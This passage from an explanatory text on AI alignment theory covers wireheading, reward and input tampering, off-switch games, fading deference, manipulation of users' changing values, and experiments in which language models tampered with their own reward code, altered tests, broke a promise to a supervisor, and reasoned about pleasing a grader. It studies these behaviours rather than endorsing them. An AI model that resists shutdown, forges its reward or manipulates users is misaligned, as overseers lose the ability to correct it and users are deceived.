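The AI researcher Abram Demski drew a related distinction in two forum posts, using the example of a box that computes how good things are. A reward maximizer predicts the box's output and tries to make that number large, so it will break into the box if it can. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, because moving the box inside the agent solves it. The agent then becomes an observation-utility maximizer, which uses the box to compare futures. Demski likens the difference between the two agents to the difference between mentioning a function and using it, since the reward maximizer maximizes whatever function is in the box, while the observation-utility maximizer maximizes the function itself.

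The problem is hard when nobody can build the box, for example when we want the agent to satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make that person easier to satisfy. Demski doubts that Dewey's solution of putting uncertainty about the utility function inside the box is enough, or at least finds it unclear how to set up the uncertainty correctly. The later post *Stable Pointers to Value II* explains that designers still have to define how much the person likes a plan, and that the agent can usually manipulate whatever measure they choose.

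Everitt matches the easy problem to reward function tampering and the hard problem to feedback tampering, and says that input tampering fits neither. Demski would also divide input tampering into an easy part and a hard part. Computing utility on the agent's model of the world, as Hibbard proposed, solves the easy part. The hard part is guaranteeing good behavior even though no model is perfect.

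*Stable Pointers to Value II* gives an example in which the hard problem remains even though the agent's model of the world is accurate. Designers want an agent to build bridges, so they train a classifier on the agent's model, using situations that people have labeled as bridge-building or not. If the agent plans to play a video of a bridge to its own camera, the classifier can reject the plan because no bridge exists in the model. But the classifier could also learn that "building a bridge" means being one of the situations that people labeled that way for this system, which fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning. More negative examples can't rule this out, since nobody can label the same situation both positive and negative.

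Demski proposes to fix this by letting people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. They could classify bridge-building in imaginary worlds where nobody is labeling anything, which would separate the two meanings. People would need to be able to understand the agent's models, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own.

Another response is an approval-directed agent, which picks each action by how much a person would approve of it and does not plan to maximize approval over time. It uses the person's judgment the way an observation-utility maximizer uses its box, so it has no long-term reason to win the person over. But designers have to trust the agent's learned model of the person's judgment and make the agent competitive with agents that plan ahead.

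Demski also describes how the easy problem can turn into the hard one inside a single agent. An agent can have a precisely defined utility function and still be unable to calculate it. The agent is then logically uncertain, meaning it is unsure of something that follows from what it already knows, as a person may be unsure of the millionth digit of pi.

Suppose an agent's goal is whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. The agent cannot simulate that society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude. It works out that the society would realize it was a thought experiment and would simulate the real world to understand what it was deciding about. The simulation would contain an exact copy of the agent. Suppose also that the copy could break out and take control of the deliberation.

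In this situation, the copy makes the same decision as the agent. If the agent decides to take over, the ideal society concludes that the best values are the ones that are easiest to satisfy. The agent has then gained influence over what its utility function turns out to be, even though it has never touched its own code and judges every future by its present utility function. Uninfluenceable learning was supposed to prevent this by making the goal depend on a fact beyond the agent's control, but here that fact is the result of a calculation that includes the agent's own choice.

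A causal influence diagram would not reveal the problem, because the imaginary society doesn't exist and the agent's action can't causally affect its verdict. Whether the agent has an incentive to take over depends on its decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it has no such incentive, but one that also considers what its choice implies about its copies may have a strong incentive. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues assumed that current-function agents follow causal decision theory and did not explore variants based on other theories.

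Demski proposes that the agent ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its utility function and act as if it could affect only the real world. The society can then build as many copies of the agent as it likes, because each copy follows the same rule and does not interfere with the deliberation. Demski notes that this approach resembles both Armstrong's indifference and causal decision theory, and suspects a deep connection between them. But Demski also calls the picture too clean and probably badly wrong somewhere.

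## Will the agent accept correction, and values that change?

An agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction from someone who knows the goal better. That reason weakens as the agent learns, and it can disappear while the agent is still wrong about the goal. If that person's values themselves change, designers must also decide which of those values the agent should serve.

### A game with a shared reward

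*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game, played by a person and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over θ and learns about θ from what the person does. Its goal is always to maximize the person's reward, so if it learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning, it will fetch coffee without wanting any itself.

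For the value learners discussed so far, the principal's messages were simply data. In an assistance game, the principal also has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But if the robot takes this as a sign of a strong preference, it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that both are wanted and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

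This best result requires the players to coordinate perfectly beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Over time, these algorithms guarantee about 63% of what the best joint plan would have achieved. The paper also proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

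### Why an uncertain agent keeps its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies correction using a small assistance game. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the sandwich drone finds the customer in a meeting and could fly in through an open window. There is a 60% chance that the customer would welcome this, worth +10, and a 40% chance it would ruin the meeting, worth −20. The customer knows which is true and can switch the drone off before it enters.

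| What the drone does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Flies in without waiting | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes it and waits | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the customer stops the drone only when flying in would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from acting. Even if the drone put the chance of a welcome at 90%, waiting would be worth 9 and flying in 7.

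This gives the drone a reason to look after its off switch. In the first case, it would give up as much as 6 to keep the switch working, whereas an indifferent agent would discard the receiver to save a little weight.

The result holds only if the customer's decision carries information about what is good. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the drone would do better to switch itself off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that care about human preferences in general. It treats a shutdown request as a credible signal that continuing risks a worse outcome, so many such agents will favor shutting down, while an agent that doesn't care what people prefer has no such reason to.

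Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants waits more readily but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A drone with no information about the customer's preferences can't tell which proposals are worth making.

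### How deference fades

As the drone learns more, it has less to gain by waiting. If it assigns probability p to flying in being worth +10, the expected value of flying in is 30p − 20. The expected value of waiting is 10p if the customer never errs, and 11p − 2 if the customer makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Probability of a welcome | Fly in | Wait for a perfect customer | Wait for a customer who errs one time in ten |
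|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A drone that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a perfect customer and loses 1 by waiting for one who errs. With the customer who errs, it stops waiting once its confidence passes 18/19, or about 95%. Sometimes we want an agent to act without waiting for a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

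They also derived a formula for the advantage of waiting, Δ, when the robot's belief about the action's value U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone who responds to the action's real value. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks toward zero, leaving only the loss from mistaken corrections. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

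An uncertain agent defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it may do even better by observing them until it knows what they know, then pursuing the goal itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this loss of deference the "problem of fully updated deference". The post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a reply from his organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to the program of Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both 2016 papers.

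An agent that foresees this can resist correction while it is still uncertain. Suppose the drone is 60% sure of a welcome and the customer errs one time in ten. It could disable its switch, lose 0.5 of value while it studies the customer's calendar and past messages until it knows the answer, and then do the right thing. This plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.5, or 5.5, while waiting is worth 4.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their game, in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information about its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information the agent can get as well as on how accurate its confidence is.

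None of this does any harm if the agent ends up with the right goal, but its fixed evidence rule may lead it to a wrong one. In the 2022 post, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color, and is unsure only about the color. It therefore has a reason to ask people about the color, but not about whether they want the paperclips.

Designers could not ensure that the agent defers to people by keeping it permanently uncertain about its goal. It defers only if it thinks people's decisions track the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If it thinks no observation can show which goal is right, it can't learn from their decisions either, so it acts on the average of the remaining candidates. It might also find a plan that does well under every candidate, such as delivering one sandwich to the house and another to the office, and have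 no need to ask.

An agent may also have reason to defer because the person knows a fact that it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this can happen even when a robot knows the person's utility function exactly. For example, a drone that knows exactly how the customer feels about interruptions should still wait if the customer can see someone standing behind the curtain and the drone can't. This reason to defer lasts only as long as people have facts that the agent can't easily get another way.

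### Errors in what the agent takes for granted

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey showed how an ordinary programming error can remove the incentive to defer. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that its programmers got a sign wrong and gave it 2 + 52θ instead. With the faulty formula, the risky action looks better for either value of θ, so nothing the robot learns about θ will change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, the robot causes a loss of 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and since the person can never gain more than 2, the game isn't worth playing.

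Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which makes the game worth 0.9. But hard-coding fails if the robot can take a route that avoids the place where the command works. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that people can verify separately, and an agent that has some incentive to keep the module even if the agent's prior and reward function contain errors.

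In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend a robot that sometimes disobeys. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well by acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences as by following every order. Complete obedience is the best policy if and only if the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, the robot gains more from acting independently when the person makes more mistakes.

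In further simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Suppose the customer orders the drone to take a longer route to avoid waking a baby, but the drone's model contains only speed and battery use. No preference about those two things would make the order sensible, so the drone treats it as a mistake. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did well.

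Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey for a trial period while it checks its model. A robot using their preferred method of estimating preferences should nearly always agree with a person's first order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this improved the performance of robots whose models lacked features and did not hold back those with complete models. However, Carey describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It will judge its predictions of the person's choices to be perfect and, after the trial period, keep doing the wrong thing. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never obey an order to shut down.

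Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should make them err on the side of obedience. This is sensible advice, but it means designers can't rely on a robot's uncertainty alone to keep it correctable.

### Unreliable answers and private information

The guarantee in the original off-switch game is weak even without a programming error. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers Rob, an AI assistant that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always approves a good booking and rejects a bad one, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. But if there is a chance ε that her answer is misleading, because Rob mishears it or she deceives herself, deferring is worth

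$$0.9(1-\varepsilon) \times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

Once ε passes about 1.2%, Rob books without asking.

An agent can be willing to hear a person's answer without being willing to obey it. Rob still never assigns free information a negative value, as Good's theorem requires. If ε is 2%, hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob will book no matter what she says. Deferring is worth a little less than 40 because Rob would then have to act on her answer.

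Some agents may prefer not to hear a correction. Neth points out that agents giving extra weight to the worst outcome sometimes refuse free evidence because it might mislead them. An agent can also be right to refuse if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Real agents would have reason for this doubt, because exact updating is computationally hard.

Neth agrees that ignoring an order that is probably a mistake looks reasonable if the agent's prior is reasonable. But uncertainty about the goal was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the person's preferences correctly, and if the agent's obedience depends on its prior, they have to get the prior right instead.

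*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent may also bypass a person who never makes a mistake. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that will delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of system version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

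| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user can't tell which kind of code it has, and does best by approving only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. The user can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. Under this best plan, the assistant skips approval half the time even though it shares the user's goal.

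Giving the user more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, under the best plan, the assistant waits less often when the user knows the exact version than when the user knows only its first digit. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers. But Garber and colleagues found cases where slightly expanding the set of possible messages turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. More information never lowers the pair's expected payoff under the best plan, but because it can reduce deference, people may have to accept a lower payoff to keep control.

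An assistant that shares a person's goal may even have reason to limit what that person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, identified three such reasons, which we can illustrate with the drone:

- Hiding something can send a message. If the drone can't text, it might blank its video feed to warn the customer of dangerous wind. The customer loses the picture but gets the warning.
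- Hiding something can reveal a preference. If the customer always picks the fastest lunch on the menu, the drone might hide the delivery times to find out which lunch they like best.
- Hiding something can prevent a mistake, if the customer chooses less well when the menu shows too much detail.

The second reason no longer applies if the person can tell the assistant their preferences. Emmons and colleagues call this behavior interference rather than deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. A real customer probably won't know the drone's policy in that much detail.

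Some recent work tries to strengthen deference in other ways. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot assumes that the person is acting partly to teach it, which makes it respond more to the person's cues, whether or not its model is accurate. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and derives deference from rewards the agent has learned, so the agent doesn't need built-in uncertainty about its goal. *The Veto Variable* also describes Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences. This agent doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, so it has no reason to resist shutdown. An agent would keep these last two reasons to defer even after learning its goal, but designers would have to make sure that it acquires the intended rewards or preferences.

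### When a fixed target moves

All the assistance games above assume that the person's values stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. An agent that assumes Alice has one fixed utility function can't conclude that her values have changed, so it must treat the second request either as a lapse or as evidence about what she wanted all along.

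Suppose the drone assumes its customer has one permanent favorite, ham or cheese, and orders it 90% of the time. Each order changes the odds by a factor of nine. After ten ham orders, the drone gives odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 that the favorite is ham. The customer then gives up meat. The drone treats the first cheese orders as slips, and it takes ten of them to bring the odds back to even. After twenty cheese orders, the drone is as sure of cheese as it had been of ham, and concludes that the customer ordered ham by mistake ten times in a row.

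The designers can fix this by having the drone assume a 1% chance, before each order, that the favorite has switched. Two cheese orders now lower the drone's confidence that ham is the favorite to about 50%, and a third lowers it to about 10%. But even with a model of changing tastes, the drone still doesn't know which tastes to serve. And if the drone can influence those tastes, it may have a reason to change them.

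### Values now, later, or without the agent

The designers could tell the drone to serve the values the customer holds when it starts work. This freezes the goal again, so the drone may resist the customer's change of diet. Carroll and colleagues call such entrenchment "lock-in". They describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. Relearning his preferences later may not help, because the chatbot may have kept him from changing.

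Serving a person's initial values can also push them toward different ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him at it even after it makes him unhappy.

If the drone instead serves the customer's later values, it can score higher by changing them into values that are easier to satisfy. Suppose the customer has given up meat. The only vegetarian lunch is across the harbor, and 60% of those deliveries succeed. Ham is next door, and 95% succeed. Over ten lunches, respecting the customer's choice is worth 6. But the drone could spend the first lunch break persuading the customer to eat meat again, then deliver ham nine times. This plan is worth 9 × 0.95, or 8.55, by the customer's later values,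 but nothing by their present values if they now value ham at 0.

The designers could also apply the counterfactual construction to a person who changes, by using the values the customer would have had without the drone. The drone then gains nothing by changing the customer's values, but it must also ignore any improvement it helped bring about. If the customer gives up meat because of a good article the drone found for them, the new preference doesn't count. For a tutor or a therapy chatbot, changing the person may be the whole purpose.

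### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues formalize these choices by letting an agent's action affect both the world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so designers have to decide which one to use to score each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers.

| What the agent maximizes | What can go wrong |
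|---|---|
| Real-time reward: each step scored by the person's values at that step | It changes the person's values to ones that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward: every step scored by their last values | It has even more freedom to manipulate, because earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward: every step scored by their first values | It locks those values in, or makes the person miserable in pursuing them |
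| Natural shifts reward: each step scored by the values they would have had without the agent | It gets no credit for helping their values improve, and can still influence them harmfully |
| Constrained real-time reward: real-time reward, but their values must develop as they would have without the agent | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward: only the next step counts | It can still manipulate within one step, and is less capable |
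| Privileged reward: every step scored by values the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose those values, and the agent may still push the person away from them |
| ParetoUD: no worse than inaction by any values the person could come to hold, and as good as possible within that limit | Inaction may be the only option |

Another of their examples shows how real-time reward goes wrong. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first showing gets a reward of −100 under Bob's original values, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later showing gets +100 under his new values. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it gains by converting Bob.

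Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes every incentive for harmful influence. A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but a system that considers only the next step has an incentive to show users clickbait, which pleases them now and makes them distrust its recommendations later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait.

ParetoUD is their own proposal. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".) A policy π passes if, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

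$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\text{inaction})$$

where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward as scored by the values in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that can't be improved by some of those values without making it worse by others. Suppose the customer may or may not give up meat. A ham-lover would rather have cheese than no lunch, while a vegetarian would rather have no lunch than ham. The drone may then deliver cheese but not ham. In Bob's case, his original values rule out converting him, so the system has to leave him alone.

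This avoids deciding which values are right, but it rules out any action that conflicts with any set of values the person could come to hold, including ones that only manipulation would produce. If the drone could turn its customer into someone who hates all food, it would have to stay at the depot.

Designers can't use the mathematics to decide which influence is acceptable. If we change Bob's story so that the system gets him to take up exercise he dislikes at first and later enjoys, the same numbers could describe useful encouragement. Carroll and colleagues already assume that the agent knows all the person's possible reward functions and how they change, so more data about preferences wouldn't solve the problem. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it.

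## Do these predictions hold for AI systems that are trained?

The theory of value learning assumes an agent with a utility function and a formula for using it. Developers of current AI systems write neither. They train a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable parameters. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The theory's conclusions therefore don't automatically apply to a trained network.

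Experiments and incidents up to late 2026 support one of the theory's predictions, that systems trained on reward can come to pursue the reward and tamper with the process that produces it. There is very little evidence about value learners, because almost nobody has built one outside small simulations.

### A message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that an advanced agent learning its goal from observations can't distinguish a message about the goal from what the message refers to. We might send a large reward to indicate that something in the world pleased us. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased us, and no observation can refute this.

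In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that always displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that its reward equals the number on the box, or that it equals the number the camera sees. Both hypotheses fit its past rewards equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

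The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and keeping everyone else away from it.

In Cohen's account, the problem arises because any reward has to reach the agent through some physical channel. A badly written reward function can't be the cause, since the box reports exactly what the designers care about. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

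Designers might try to teach the agent the difference by holding up the paper themselves during training and pressing a button that means "ignore this reward". But the agent can then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which again fits all the data. Cohen thinks that enough such lessons might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent dismisses it, and would like someone to test this.

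Everitt and Hutter met the same difficulty because one of their candidate utility functions assigned each state whatever reward the sensor reported there. The designers of a value learner can delete that candidate, but the developers of a trained network cannot, because the network has no list of candidates to edit.

### The six assumptions

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions, several of which can fail.

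| Assumption | Where it can fail, or who disputes it |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a network can do well by trained habit; Turner questions how far training produces such reasoning |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and seeks useful information | Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that doesn't |
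| It has no strong initial bias toward the hypothesis its designers intended | Chess, where "I get reward for winning" is by far the simpler explanation |
| Experiments cost it little | Agents that count only the next few rewards |
| Some plan open to the agent would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents in sufficiently strict confinement |
| An advanced agent can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | Cohen considers this clear; the interviewer suggests that several equally capable agents might check one another |

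The sandwich drone shows how the assumptions about bias, cost and planning work together. Suppose honest deliveries earn an average rating of 0.8, and the drone assigns a 1% chance to the hypothesis that its reward is simply the number in the app's database. It can test this by skipping a delivery and entering a perfect rating itself. If the hypothesis is false, the drone gets nothing for that delivery. If it is true, the drone can collect 1 every time from then on. With N deliveries left after the test, testing is worthwhile if

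$$0.01\,(1 + N) + 0.99 \times 0.8N > 0.8\,(N + 1)$$

This holds once N exceeds 395. If the drone assigns the hypothesis a probability of only one in a billion, N must exceed about 4 billion. A drone that counts only ten deliveries, including the one it skips, would need to assign the hypothesis a probability of at least 29%.

The calculation leaves out the chance that somebody notices the forged rating and switches the drone off. Cohen expects a far-sighted agent to take that chance into account, which is why the last two assumptions concern lasting control. Without such control, tampering would be a poor way to collect reward over the long run.

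Most proposed remedies deliberately make one assumption false. Cohen's pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst prediction among the hypotheses that still fit its experience. It has never tried forging a rating, so at least one of those hypotheses will predict a bad result. Another proposal confines the agent in a sealed room with its operator and has it count only the reward it receives before the door opens. The agent could still deceive the operator, but it would gain nothing from a plan that continued outside. Cohen and colleagues also discuss imitating people, inferring goals from behavior, and quantilization, which means choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one. They have concerns about all of these approaches.

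On the last assumption, Cohen doubts that similarly capable agents would keep one another in check. If one of them offered a plan that secured maximum reward for every agent, the others would have no reason to refuse.

### Does reward become the aim?

The AI researcher Alex Turner objects to an earlier step in the argument, Dewey's claim that reinforcement learners "by definition" act to maximize the rewards they expect to observe. In a discussion with Demski, Turner argued that this misunderstands what reward does. Reward, in his view, shapes the network by strengthening whatever led to the rewarded action, and the network need not represent reward at all. A drone that earns high ratings for deliveries might learn to take sandwiches to porches without trying to maximize its ratings.

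Turner also thinks the order of events matters. If the network comes to care about deliveries before it knows that ratings exist, further training will keep strengthening that concern. A tendency to pursue ratings might then receive so little reinforcement that it never develops. Turner thinks the useful question is which rewards would build good values into a network, and when to give them.

A trained agent could also leave its reward channel alone because it would judge tampering with it by the values it has now. Hibbard gave the same reason for avoiding methamphetamine. But this depends on what the agent has learned to value. If a drone has learned to value seeing a perfect rating on the screen, its current values already favor forging one.

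Demski accepted Turner's criticism of the words "by definition" but argued that a problem remains. Training can discourage a tendency only by scoring it lower than the alternatives. A network that aims for good feedback and accurately predicts how the grader will respond will score at least as well as an equally competent network that aims to do the task. Feedback therefore cannot penalize it for having the wrong aim.

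For example, suppose the drone sometimes crushes a sandwich on the way. One network goes back for a fresh one, arrives late and gets a rating of 0.8. Another network photographs the crushed sandwich from its undamaged side and gets a 1. Training favors the second network. If the customer sometimes notices and gives a 0, a network that predicts ratings well will learn to take the picture only when it will fool the customer.

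They also disagreed about Turner's point on timing. Demski suspected, with low confidence, that a large network contains the beginnings of every such tendency from the start, so the order of training makes little difference. Demski thought this more likely for language models than for reinforcement learning. Turner answered that the argument proves too much, because if an AI that cares about diamonds learns about its training and then switches off its own learning, no later reward can change what it cares about.

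In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds to Turner's view with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games and find out what counts as success in each one. The agent must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what to do. Whatever we call that observation, the agent can interfere with it. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect reward far better than any person without trying to.

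Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, because natural selection favored people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people have actually lived, so it has not had time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arise.

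The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that a network may learn to pursue its task and ignore the reward. Cohen describes such a network as having an enormous bias toward the intended hypothesis, while Turner would say that it just wants to do the task. Experiments are needed to find out which kinds of training produce such networks.

### From flattery to tampering

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether learning minor cheating leads to more serious cheating. They trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, beginning with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A later task let the model alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never had in training.

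Anthropic compares this kind of tampering to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their salary. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

Nobody had rewarded the model for editing its reward code, so it must have learned something more general than the cheats it had practiced. But it tampered in only about one trial in 730. The experiment showed that reward tampering could emerge from milder cheating, but not whether the model was aiming at reward.

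### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Changing what a model believes about its grader should change its behavior if the model is aiming at reward, but have little effect if reward has only built habits. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this difference to test models from OpenAI and elsewhere.

Models may not accept claims in a prompt, so the researchers taught a model what its grader wanted by training it further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated a chosen fact as true. One copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the Python programming language, while another authority wants ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The authority might be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation.

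For a feature f, such as list comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

G is what the grader rewards and D is what the other authority wants. If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second copy 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the other authority instead would have a negative gap.

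Without the opposing authority, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model might infer that users also want comprehensions, or might use them just because the documents mention them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents discussing a model's tendency to cheat for reward could raise or lower its cheating, even without demonstrating it.

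The opposing authority also makes this a useful test for value learning. A value learner should pay attention to what its grader rewards as long as that is evidence of what the designers want. Once it learns that the designers want the opposite, it should do what the designers want. We would therefore expect a large gap in the grader's favor from a reward-seeker, but not from a well-designed value learner.

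Højmark and colleagues applied the test to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later copies. When they set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small throughout. Reinforcement learning had made the model more responsive to its grader, but not to authorities in general.

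The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. Whether the late copy kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. This belief affected the early copy much less. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

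Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward. The trained model's grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. Another model, which Redwood judged to have absorbed the cheating less deeply, changed far less. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's behavior favored the target it was trained to please.

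This is the best evidence so far on the dispute between Turner and Cohen, and it counts against the idea that reward instills only habits. In one example, a copy of the model from late in training was asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4, which a fixed habit of following instructions wouldn't produce.

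The results don't refute Turner's point about timing, because Turner imagined an agent that forms its values before it learns how its training works, whereas language models can learn about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The trend comes from a single training run that had not yet included safety training.

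### A model trained where cheating worked

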